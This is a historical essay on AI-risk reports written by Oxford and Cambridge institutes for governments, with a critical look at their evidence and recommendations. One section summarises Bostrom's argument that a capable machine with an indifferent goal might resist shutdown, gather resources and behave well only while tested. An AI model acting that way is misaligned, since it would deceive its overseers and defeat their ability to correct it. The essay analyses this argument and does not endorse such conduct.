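# Oxford and Cambridge reports on AI risk for policymakers, 2015 to 2021

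## The institutes, their central worry and how advice reaches government

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge wrote a series of reports asking governments to prepare for the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The researchers were mostly philosophers and scientists from small university institutes, and several of their reports also covered engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Their request was unusual for a ministry because it concerned a disaster without precedent. Officials who plan for floods can start from the record of past floods, but the worst outcome in these reports was the end of humanity or of its prospects. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced much of the subject's vocabulary, told the journal Global Policy that this has never happened in human history. The kind of machine that most worried the researchers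 did not exist either, so they had to argue from first principles and expert opinion, and then find something useful for civil servants to do in the meantime.

### The institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was the oldest of these institutes. Bostrom founded it in 2005, at first for three years, with money from James Martin. Martin's school of interdisciplinary institutes at Oxford pressed its members to say what their research would change in the world. FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. These figures come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history that Sandberg warns is neither unbiased nor complete. AI became FHI's main subject only after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest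 and became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. The institute closed in April 2024.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Price had met Tallinn the year before and asked what he did these days. According to Price's account in the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to get people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price wanted the new centre to write a manual for managing risks of this sort.

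The other bodies were smaller or came later. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Price, opened in 2016 as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It studied the effects of AI in general, including present ones. The Global Priorities Project, run jointly by FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, worked on how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the project's 2017 report for diplomats, *Existential Risk*, which states the basic ideas unusually plainly. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body, funded and published surveys of worldwide risks, some with Oxford researchers. In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on British policy by Toby Ord of FHI and ten co-authors.

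These were separate organisations, but some of the same people worked across them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as executive director of CSER from October 2014 and as a senior manager at FHI until April 2015, so he helped to run both for about half a year. Haydn Belfield co-wrote both the Finnish report and *Future Proof*. When two of these bodies recommend the same measure, they may not have reached independent judgments, because the field was small enough that the same few people could simply have talked to one another.

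### Existential risk, global catastrophic risk, superintelligence

The Global Priorities Project rated the seriousness of a risk by how many people it would affect, how badly it would affect them, and how likely it is. An existential risk is extreme in the first two respects. It threatens either the premature extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. On this definition, a catastrophe that leaves survivors can still be existential if they can never rebuild.

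Global catastrophic risk is the wider term, covering very large harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Authors set the lower threshold at different levels. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which the Global Priorities Project retold for its diplomatic readers, illustrates the difference between the two terms. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second destroys all the history that might have followed. If the survivors of the first war recovered, that war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

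In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) wrote that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and surveyed rival definitions, including lost potential and a loss in the expected value of the future. Usage at the institutes also varied. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* describes CSER's subject as risks of extinction or "civilisational collapse", but the Finnish report's definition would exclude a collapse from which people recovered. The difference hardly matters for most of the measures the institutes proposed, since the same precaution would serve against both extinction and a recoverable collapse. It matters much more for the argument that extinction deserves priority over every lesser disaster.

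A superintelligence is a machine that outperforms humans at all relevant intellectual tasks. The Global Priorities Project cited a 2014 survey of AI experts to indicate the timescale. The median respondent put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%, and the chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years at 75%. The project advised scepticism about these numbers, given the small sample, the selection of respondents and the general unreliability of such opinions. It used them only to show that the possibility deserved attention.

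### The argument about losing control

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offered a reason why a very capable machine would be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm. His reasoning underlies much of what the institutes later told governments, though the policy reports seldom set it out in full.

Bostrom began by separating intelligence from goals. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could use that skill to pursue any goal, including one that people would find pointless, such as calculating the digits of pi for ever. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a machine would not necessarily be wise or kind, however clever it was.

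Certain intermediate goals help with any final goal. A machine that computes pi will compute more digits if nobody switches it off or gives it a different task, and if it has better hardware and more energy and matter. So agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Even a modest goal may not limit how much a machine does. Suppose a machine must make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it succeeded by counting them again, and then by building better counting instruments. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the machine's goal gives no weight to what further checks use up, it has no reason to stop.

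If the machine's goal leaves out human welfare, as "compute the digits of pi" does, nothing in that goal counts against harming people. People use resources that the machine could use, and they might try to turn it off. The machine could well cooperate with them for as long as that produced more digits, but Bostrom warned that its behaviour would change once it expected to do better without them. This is awkward for any regulator, because the natural way to check a system is to test it, and a test shows how the system behaves while people are still in control.

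Bostrom qualified these claims. The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible, and he allowed that designers might build one that valued human welfare, though he thought a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to make. The argument that a superintelligence would seek unlimited resources is strongest if it has no serious rivals; competition would complicate the argument in ways he said nobody yet understood. An agent that could not easily get and use resources might not find it worthwhile to acquire more.

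Later philosophers have questioned the second step. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some biases, including one towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. But he did not find that such an agent would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or gather resources. One reply is that Bostrom's claim was about moves that put an agent in a better position to act later, so a model of isolated choices tests something else. That reply seems fair, but it leaves open how strong the tendency is. The argument gives a reason to expect trouble from a powerful system with a badly chosen goal, but it does not supply a probability, which would help a government decide how much to spend.

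In the Finnish report, the Global Priorities Project used much milder language to describe two routes to disaster to diplomats. Superintelligence might make other dangers worse, by upsetting the political balance between states or by helping people create other dangerous technologies. Or it might do grave harm unintentionally, because it was too opaque and too powerful for anyone to ensure it behaved well. The report did not use the paperclip example, and an official could accept the second route without any view about what goals a superintelligent machine would have.

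### Why governments might do too little

Even if an official accepts that the risk is real, there are reasons to expect the government to underinvest in reducing it. The Global Priorities Project took these reasons mostly from ordinary economics.

Reducing an existential risk is a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's people. If a safety measure cost Britain £1 million and brought the world £50 million in benefits, spread evenly per person, Britain's share would be less than £500,000. The measure would be worthwhile for the world as a whole, but a British treasury that counted only British benefits would turn it down. Each country does better by waiting for another to act. Within a state, governments can use taxation to solve this problem for things like defence and clean air, but no comparable authority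 exists above states, and governments join treaties only by consent.

The good is also intergenerational, because most of the people who would gain from humanity's survival have not been born and cannot vote. The present generation can enjoy the savings from doing nothing and leave the danger to its successors. The Global Priorities Project pointed out that governments sometimes look much further ahead, and have considered periods of up to a million years when planning nuclear waste storage. Officials probably found an appeal to fairness between generations easier to accept than the project's other, bolder philosophical argument, that the future is so valuable that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous amount. The project cautioned against overconfidence in that second argument.

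The lack of precedent is another difficulty. Few existing treaties or agencies fit a technology that nobody has built, and it is hard to say what new ones should look like. People also tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and this one has none. A large number of potential victims does not make up for that. The project cited a 1992 experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds; the answers were $80, $78 and $88.

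The project's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, nearly every state ratified it, and it worked without a central enforcer, although much of the benefit goes to later generations. So free riding is not inevitable. But scientists had already measured the damage to the ozone layer when governments agreed to act, and no such measurement was available for the AI reports.

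### How advice enters British government

Most of the institutes' advice went to the British state, which receives outside expertise through several channels, none of which obliges ministers to act.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and the cabinet and heads the Government Office for Science. The adviser can commission reviews and invite outside experts to contribute, as Mark Walport did for his annual report of 2014. This brings their ideas close to the centre of government under a respected name, but what happens next depends on whether a department takes them up.

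Parliament gathers advice through its own select committees, cross-party groups of members of the Commons or the Lords that each examine a department or a subject. When a committee opens an inquiry, it publishes its questions and calls for written evidence, which anyone may submit and which the committee normally publishes. It then questions a smaller number of witnesses in person and issues a report with recommendations. By convention, the government replies within about two months. Because the process leaves a public record, a historian can sometimes trace a sentence from a submission to a committee's report and then to the government's reply. Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom and Ord, though an invitation shows that a committee wanted to listen and not that anyone acted on the advice.

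All-party parliamentary groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers with a common interest. They have no official powers, and outside organisations often do their administrative work. The University of Cambridge credits CSER's team with creating the group for Future Generations, which promoted long-term thinking among parliamentarians. Sam Hilton, one of its coordinators, was also a research affiliate at CSER and a co-author of *Future Proof*.

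Some advice leaves almost no public record. Ó hÉigeartaigh lists a 2014 policy brief on unprecedented technological risks that the British government requested, of which only a redacted version is public. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, in *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, reports that he has advised the government up to ministerial level. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such conversations mattered more than any published document or very little.

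The Cabinet Office publishes the National Risk Register as the open version of a classified assessment. The register rates possible emergencies by likelihood and impact so that departments and local services know what to plan for. The institutes had good reason to want their subject included, but the method suited it badly because editions from these years looked at most about five years ahead. A hypothetical catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has a chance of about 0.5% over five years and nearly 10% over a century. An official considering only the five-year figure can reasonably rank it near the bottom of the register.

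## 2014: a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014) is a chapter about the possible extinction of humanity. Nick Beckstead of FHI and Toby Ord, then at the Oxford Martin School, wrote it for the first annual report of Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The Government Office for Science published the chapter in November 2014.

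The invitation grew out of an earlier policy brief, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), which had circulated inside the British government. Beckstead, Ord and five others, including Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote the brief. The public copy is dated September 2014, only two months before the annual report came out, so officials probably saw an earlier version. Ian Goldin, the director of Ord's school, wrote a different chapter of the annual report, as the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced on its website.

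Walport's report came in two volumes, both called *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. A short volume gave his own conclusions. The other, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), presented the evidence in twelve chapters by outside experts, with case studies on topics such as flooding, fracking and genetically modified crops. Beckstead and Ord wrote chapter 10, and Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER added a one-page case study. The stated audience was policymakers, legislators, business people, researchers and anyone else interested in the link between risk and innovation. A disclaimer said that the contents were not the policy of any government or organisation, and Walport's foreword described the chapters as important evidence but also as the contributors' personal views. The chief scientific adviser had commissioned chapter 10, but that did not mean the government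 agreed with it.

### Why the chapter concentrated on human-made risks

Beckstead and Ord began by praising technology. Average British income had risen more than sevenfold in 150 years and life expectancy had doubled to 80, and these gains already account for the harm from accidents. They presented existential risk as a possible exception to this good record.

They then argued that natural disasters are unlikely to cause human extinction soon. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction from natural disasters were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. Since humans did survive, the true risk is probably lower. *Homo erectus*, an ancestral species, lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries. At a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰,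 or about 2.7%. The chapter gives both results as under 2%, which is a slip in the second case, but it doesn't affect the argument, since a risk of 1 in 4,600 would give 2%.

This calculation may be biased, because only survivors can do it, and they would find a long record of survival however dangerous the past had been. The chapter also gives a figure for mammals that is less prone to this bias, since most mammal species could have vanished without affecting who was left to count them. The median mammal species lasts about 2.2 million years, which corresponds to a constant extinction risk of roughly 1 in 32,000 per century.

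Human-made risks have no such long record, so Beckstead and Ord relied on the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was "somewhere between one out of three and even". They asked whether humanity could expect to survive 500 or 5,000 centuries of such technology. This is much weaker evidence than the fossil record, because Kennedy was guessing at the chance of a war, and a nuclear war might well leave survivors. Still, comparing natural and human-made risks doesn't require much precision, because the natural risk is so small that a human-made risk of 1% per century would be many times larger.

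There was some laboratory evidence of the danger from engineered disease. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a strain with a 60% death rate even among mice immune to the original. Beckstead and Ord had no comparable experiment for AI. They said that AI with general abilities existed only in very primitive forms, and turned to the opinions of AI researchers.

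### The survey of AI researchers

Beckstead and Ord's main evidence was a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom (2016) later published in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents estimated when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They used the replies from one group, the 100 most-cited authors in AI, of whom 29 answered. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine existing by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. For its long-run effect on humanity, the group put 60% on a good outcome (including 20% on an extremely good one), 19% on a roughly neutral one, 13% on a bad one short of catastrophe and 8% on an existential catastrophe.

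By the end of 2024, the first of those dates, no machine could do most human jobs, as someone who put the chance at 10% would have expected.

Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take the numbers at face value, for four reasons. AI researchers are experts in building systems, but not necessarily in how those systems will affect society. Past predictions about AI have a mixed record. The percentages express how confident individuals felt, not a measured objective chance. And 29 people out of 100 may not represent the field.

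The full results give further reason to treat the 8% figure with caution. Beckstead and Ord attributed it to the median respondent, but Müller and Bostrom reported it as a mean, which a few high answers can raise. For example, twenty-five answers of 2% and four of 45% would also average about 8%. The survey also went to three other groups, whose answers varied a good deal.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
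|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| All groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The people most inclined to attend a conference on general AI were also the most worried about it. Beckstead and Ord could have used the overall 18% and chose the more sober group, which was to their credit. (The Global Priorities Project later gave Finland's diplomats the date for all groups, 2040.)

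Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their averages, and 28 of the 170 respondents had ticked that box for the 90% question, so the later dates look more certain than they were. Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied. Two answered, and both expected the machine sooner than the rest of their group, but two answers are weak evidence. The survey was also not wholly independent of the chapter, since Ord had helped to word the questions.

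### The sceptical panel of 2009

Beckstead and Ord contrasted the survey with the findings of a panel of researchers who had reached a different view. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the panel in 2008 to consider the long-term future of the field. About 20 leading researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, and one of three subgroups considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about both a large-scale loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were.

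Beckstead and Ord doubted that the panel had reported the field's level of concern accurately, because the survey seemed to show more worry and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had begun to speak publicly about existential risk. They also complained that the panel included no one who was worried and gave no reasons for its confidence.

The complaint about missing reasons is fair. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but their interim report doesn't give one. The doubt about whether the panel was representative is weaker, because Beckstead and Ord had just explained that 29 replies might not represent the field, then used the same replies to question whether 20 panellists did.

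The two groups may also have disagreed less than the chapter suggests. The panel met about four years before the survey of top authors, and opinion changed in between. Selman, who co-chaired the panel, recalled in slides called *Intelligence Explosion* that its members had felt "no high urgency for immediate action", but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear. Even in 2009 the panel had supported more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. Beckstead and Ord quoted the recommendation about verification but left out the one about intelligence explosions, though it would have helped their case. By 2014 Horvitz had set up a long-running programme to study AI and its effects, which he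 traced back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

### From disagreement to horizon scanning

Beckstead and Ord concluded that it is impossible to rule out a genuine risk, because some AI researchers see a real chance of disaster while others are sceptical. They therefore recommended that government look into the problem more deeply and include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of future risks and opportunities.

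As it stands, this step needs more support. An enormous number of imaginable disasters can't be ruled out, and no government could study them all. Disagreement among experts shows that a question is open, but not whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a million.

The missing premises come a little later in the chapter, in a general list of reasons why existential risks are hard to regulate. The possible loss is so large that even a very small probability may be unacceptable. Technology may arrive faster than politicians expect. And a society cannot learn by trial and error from a mistake that ends it. Beckstead and Ord also limited their demand for precautions to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility", which excludes invented disasters. So the survey only has to show that some competent people considered the danger and did not dismiss it, and 29 replies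 with a doubtful average are enough for that.

With these premises added, the argument holds, mainly because the request is so cheap. A few officials would have to read papers and talk to researchers. The same reasoning would not justify licensing AI laboratories or halting research, and Beckstead and Ord asked for neither. Their doubts about expert forecasts also weaken both sides equally: if AI researchers are poor judges of the long-term future, the panel's comfort deserves no more trust than the survey's alarm.

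It is harder to say what horizon scanning would achieve. It is worth funding only if officials might see something that would change what they do, and the chapter names no warning sign to watch for and no point at which officials should act. A scanning team could have added AI to its list in 2015, noted that experts disagreed, and copied the entry forward every year. Such a team ought to notice developments like the improvement in machine perception that Selman described. But by his account, the advance in neural networks behind it had surprised the field, and many researchers had moved away from the method before it began to work, so civil servants would have needed very good contacts to anticipate it.

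Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case study was about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, and mentioned AI only in passing. They usefully pointed out that a government can decline to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere, at least for now, whereas the short-term benefits and commercial pressure behind some other dangerous technologies are strong enough that somebody will probably develop them anyway. The practical task is then to steer that development, though Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't say how.

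### More specific requests in the September brief

The Future of Humanity Institute's earlier brief went much further. It proposed an independent review of unprecedented risks, modelled on the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. (Nicholas Stern, who led that review, co-wrote the opening chapter of Walport's evidence volume.) The brief also recommended including these risks in horizon scanning and in risk registers "with appropriate timelines", a sensible condition because the National Risk Register looked only a few years ahead.

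The chapter also proposed changes to how laboratories work. Scientists and engineers could report safety concerns anonymously to an official contact. Institutes doing dangerous research would have to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, so that riskier work cost them more. Companies that make DNA to order would screen every order and check who was buying. Most of the concrete measures dealt with biology. The only one specific to AI was a subsidy for safe virtual environments in which developers would test new systems by default.

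The brief estimated that insurance against a catastrophe would be worth at least $200 billion a year. It valued all future economic activity at over $2,000 trillion, and assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of it and had a 10% chance of happening over the century, or about 0.1% a year. The 10% probability came from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, so the estimate depends on the guesses of people who had chosen to attend such a conference.

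Chapter 10 left out the price, the Stern-style review, the insurance and the test environments, and made only general calls for horizon scanning, foresight programmes, risk assessments and research. Its language was also more careful. The brief had said that leading researchers believed there was a 7% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, without the four cautions that chapter 10 attached to its 8% figure. It is unclear why Beckstead and Ord dropped the proposals. They may have thought that recommendations were Walport's job, but Stern and his colleagues included some in their own chapter. Chapter 10 was easier for a sceptical official to accept than the brief, but it proposed much less for the official to do.

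### Walport's reply

*Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014), the short volume that responded to the evidence, has one paragraph on the subject. In that paragraph, Walport and his co-author Claire Craig, director of the Government Office for Science, warned readers about the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology might set off unforeseen consequences and endanger the human race. They cited chapter 10 on the "very narrow class" of severe events about which there is little evidence, and agreed that "we must constantly scan the horizon" for them. They added that humans had opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire.

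Walport agreed in principle to what Beckstead and Ord had asked for, but he plainly did not share their concern. None of the recommendations that he and Craig highlighted dealt with existential risk. They wanted to develop the National Risk Register further, but as a guide to spending on infrastructure and resilience. Their general method was to judge specific uses of a technology and to calculate risk from the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. That works for a nanoparticle in a household product, but it was a poor fit for existential risk because no one could estimate exposure to a machine that did not exist.

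Two days after the launch, the Royal Society of Biology quoted the Pandora's box warning in *Innovation and GM* (2014), a news item about genetic modification and British life sciences. The item presented the warning as advice to focus on particular applications instead.

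## 2016 and 2017: proposals for a foreign ministry and evidence to Parliament

Walport had agreed that governments should scan the horizon for catastrophes, but he did not say which ones mattered most or who should act on them. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) tried to answer both questions by explaining the main risks, how one might set off another, and who could and should do something about them. The Global Challenges Foundation published the survey at the end of April 2016. Four of the five authors worked at the Global Priorities Project and the fifth, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, at FHI.

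The authors counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of the world's population, which in 2016 meant about 740 million people. Few events in history qualify. According to Davis (2016), in *These Are The Biggest Threats To The Future Of Humanity*, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed up to 100 million people, about 5% of everyone alive, which is only half the threshold. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, counted two events that had passed it, both pandemics.

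The survey distinguished ongoing risks, which could strike in any year, from emerging risks such as AI, which were unlikely at present but might grow as technology advanced. It also ranked the risks by how likely they were in the next five years. In Gizmodo Australia's summary, nuclear war and pandemics, natural or engineered, came first, followed by extreme climate change, geoengineering and AI, and then asteroids and supervolcanoes. The survey's language about AI was mild. The International Business Times quoted its warning that engineered pathogens could be far more damaging than natural ones, while AI could cause "massive disruption" in the longer run.

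A five-year window is natural for a government planner, but it lowers AI's ranking for the same reason that the National Risk Register left it out. The ranking has held up reasonably well. Covid-19 spread around the world in 2020, within the five years, though it killed well under 1% of the world's population, far below the threshold. AI caused no catastrophe in that period, and the authors had not expected it to.

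### The 0.1% chance of extinction

Many readers learned of the survey through a comparison with car crashes. The survey said that the Stern Review of 2006 had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, but a full-page quotation in large type called this an estimate. On that figure, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. The Atlantic published an article based on this comparison on 29 April. A few days later Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes*, wrote in Fortune that the Stern Review believed the figure, and compared it with an American's 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a crash in a given year.

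A risk of 0.1% a year compounds to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The 0.1% is an assumption, so the 9.5% is not evidence that the risk is alarmingly high.

In his study of climate change, Nicholas Stern had to decide how much weight to give benefits that arrive long after the money is spent. Economists usually discount such benefits, partly because people are impatient. Stern thought it wrong for a government to care less about people simply because they will live later. He kept one reason for discounting, which is that humanity might no longer exist to enjoy the benefit. He chose a rate of 0.1% a year to include that possibility in his calculations, and had not set out to measure the risk of extinction. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for about 90% of the same benefit today. At 1% a year it would count for about 37%. At zero, a benefit that continued for ever would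 have infinite value, and the calculation would no longer give a usable answer.

The 0.1% was an assumption that made a model work. An estimate is based on evidence, such as a count of past cases, a study of a mechanism or a survey of experts, and new evidence can show it to be wrong. Stern could have doubled his figure to see how much his conclusions about climate policy depended on it, but that would have taught him nothing about the risk of extinction. Taken literally, the figure is also a strange forecast. A constant risk of 0.1% a year excludes any possibility that the danger might pass, and it gives humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm.

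The mistake was easy to make because FHI's 2014 policy brief had also used a risk of about 0.1% a year. That figure was a collection of guesses from a poll of people at an Oxford conference, and it referred to a catastrophe that need not kill everyone. Someone who knew both documents might have thought that two separate inquiries had reached the same answer, but the other document's figure was a modelling choice.

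An anonymous critic on Tumblr spotted the problem within days. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016), the Global Priorities Project published a correction that accepted and linked to the criticism, and persuaded The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine's note then made a new error, giving the figure as .01, which was ten times too high. Sandman thought the project had done as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that its main point survived. People take precautions against car crashes although they know a crash is unlikely, so they could do the same for catastrophes.

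That is fair up to a point. Nobody needs a precise probability to justify some precautions, and the survey said elsewhere that nobody could estimate the risk of extinction robustly. But a finance ministry would want to know how much to spend on precautions, and the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters a great deal to that decision. The figure was even less useful for AI because it combined every possible cause of extinction.

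### From 107 ideas to three

Sandman also suggested that warnings about extinction often fail because many people are convinced that nothing can be done. By then, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs was paying the Global Priorities Project to find out what diplomats could do. The result was *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, the 2017 report whose account of the basic ideas appeared at the start of this history. Haydn Belfield wrote it with the five people who had written the 2016 survey. He had worked as a senior parliamentary researcher for a member of the shadow cabinet, according to a biography from the Future of Life Institute (2019).

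The work began in Oxford in February 2016, when twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden met for two days. The organisers wanted concrete objectives that somebody could reach within five to ten years. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the participants thought of more than 140, then ranked them in one session on impact and another on how achievable they were. The top three were:

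- a series of side events on existential risk at conferences such as Davos
- a $1 million prize for alternative sources of food
- international planning for an engineered pandemic

Objectives that would help people work on existential risk in the future tended to do better than those that would reduce the risk directly, such as persuading a large country to store six months' worth of food and fertiliser. The institute admitted that this might reflect who took part.

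In all, more than 50 researchers and policymakers contributed through three workshops in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki. In an appendix, the Global Priorities Project explained how it chose between their ideas. It started from 107, fewer than the February meeting alone had produced, so the team must already have merged or discarded some. It then removed duplicates, ideas too vague to imply a course of action, ideas that only one actor could carry out, and ideas of little relevance to the international community, such as one that mainly concerned a single research community.

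Each member of the team scored the remaining ideas separately and in random order, considering how hard an idea would be to implement, how much good it would do and how much money and effort other people were already putting into it. The team kept the fifteen highest scorers and added two more from categories that would otherwise have had none. After looking at the likely effects, the institutions involved and the path to implementation, it cut these seventeen to six. It then consulted specialists and kept three.

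This procedure was more careful than those behind most lists of policy recommendations, and the appendix shows where an idea failed. The results still depended on the judgment of a small team. The authors expected that a group with a different background would have produced a different list, and they warned that they might have made errors in fields where they lacked expertise.

### The three recommendations

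The first recommendation was to develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, the cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, probably with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. It would be quick and cheap, so a government facing severe warming might well be tempted to use it. A single country could start alone, and other countries might try to reverse the effect. If the world came to depend on a thick layer of particles and then stopped replacing them for more than a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. No treaty dealt explicitly with solar geoengineering.

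The paper asked diplomats only to learn about geoengineering and work towards codes of conduct for experiments. It took no position on rules for deployment, because rules written early may not fit the technology that eventually arrives, and governments that wait until it is ready may be too late. Diplomats could start from drafts by academics, who had already written five "Oxford Principles", one of which was that governance should come before deployment, and a more detailed code of conduct.

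The second recommendation was to plan internationally for a severe engineered pandemic and to rehearse the plans. Existing exercises mostly dealt with natural outbreaks in one country or region. Those that did consider an attack usually assumed a known disease such as plague or smallpox, with no dangerous new properties. An engineered pathogen might resist the standard treatments and appear in several places at once, and health officials would have to work with security services to find out whether the release was deliberate or accidental. Exercises have changed policy before. In 2002 the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had shown how badly prepared the country was. The report also warned that countries that plan together in detail reveal what they can and cannot defend against, so the most thorough planning might only be possible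 between close allies.

The third recommendation was to build international attention to existential risk in general. A United Nations General Assembly resolution could mention the possibility of human extinction. Colleges for diplomats could teach a day on the subject, and the authors had already given a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The UN could set up a small team on existential risk inside an existing agency and later turn it into a separate office. The authors also considered making reckless exposure of the world to extinction a crime against humanity. They decided against recommending this because the amendment to the International Criminal Court's statute would be very hard to pass and several important states had not joined the court.

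They acknowledged that this third recommendation might achieve little. Every one of these steps could succeed and still produce "no tangible results", and a large reduction in risk might happen without the UN. They argued for trying mainly because such changes can take so long. A protocol banning blinding laser weapons, a modest change to the law of war, came into force 12 years after a state first raised the issue in 1986. The attention might also lead one senior person to work on the problem. This is plausible, but no ministry could evaluate it in advance or easily tell afterwards whether it had worked.

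### Why AI was left without a recommendation

The 2017 report has a page on AI, though none of its three recommendations is about AI. It describes superintelligence as likely to bring significantly larger changes than the Industrial Revolution did. It notes that researchers had only recently recognised some of the technical problems in designing AI systems that do not cause accidents, and cites a 2016 paper on those problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues. If superintelligence arrived before anyone had solved them, the report says, it could itself be an existential risk.

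The authors described the other ideas that reached the later stages, and none of those was specific to AI either. The appendix does not list the roughly 90 ideas eliminated in the first round, so nobody outside the team can tell how many of them concerned AI. Several general ideas on the shortlist could have covered AI along with other technologies, and the authors explained why they dropped each one or merged it into another.

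| Idea on the shortlist | What the authors decided |
|---|---|
| Much more money for research on existential risk | Reached the last six, then dropped after feedback from a workshop |
| Agreement between publishers not to print dangerous findings | Reached the last six, then dropped because export controls might make it unnecessary |
| Support and protection for responsible whistleblowers | Dropped as difficult to do responsibly within the existing system |
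| A forecasting body for existential risk | Dropped because a general organisation could decide how much forecasting to do |
| Research on how new technology will affect diplomacy | Made part of the research funding idea, which later fell |
| A UN centre on existential risk | Absorbed into the third recommendation |

The first filter is the most likely explanation for the missing AI proposals. In 2016 most practical work on AI safety was technical and done by AI researchers, so many AI proposals would have looked like a matter for one research community. The authors applied similar reasoning to a biology proposal that did reach the shortlist, which was that laboratories should insure themselves before making dangerous pathogens. They thought the idea plausible but dropped it, partly because it was a matter for synthetic biologists. FHI's 2014 suggestion of safe virtual environments for testing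 AI would probably have met the same objection.

The check for missing categories would not have caught the gap either. The authors sorted ideas by whether they would prevent a disaster or help people survive it, whether they addressed one risk or several, and whether they acted directly or built capacity to act later. A list could be balanced in all these ways and contain nothing about AI.

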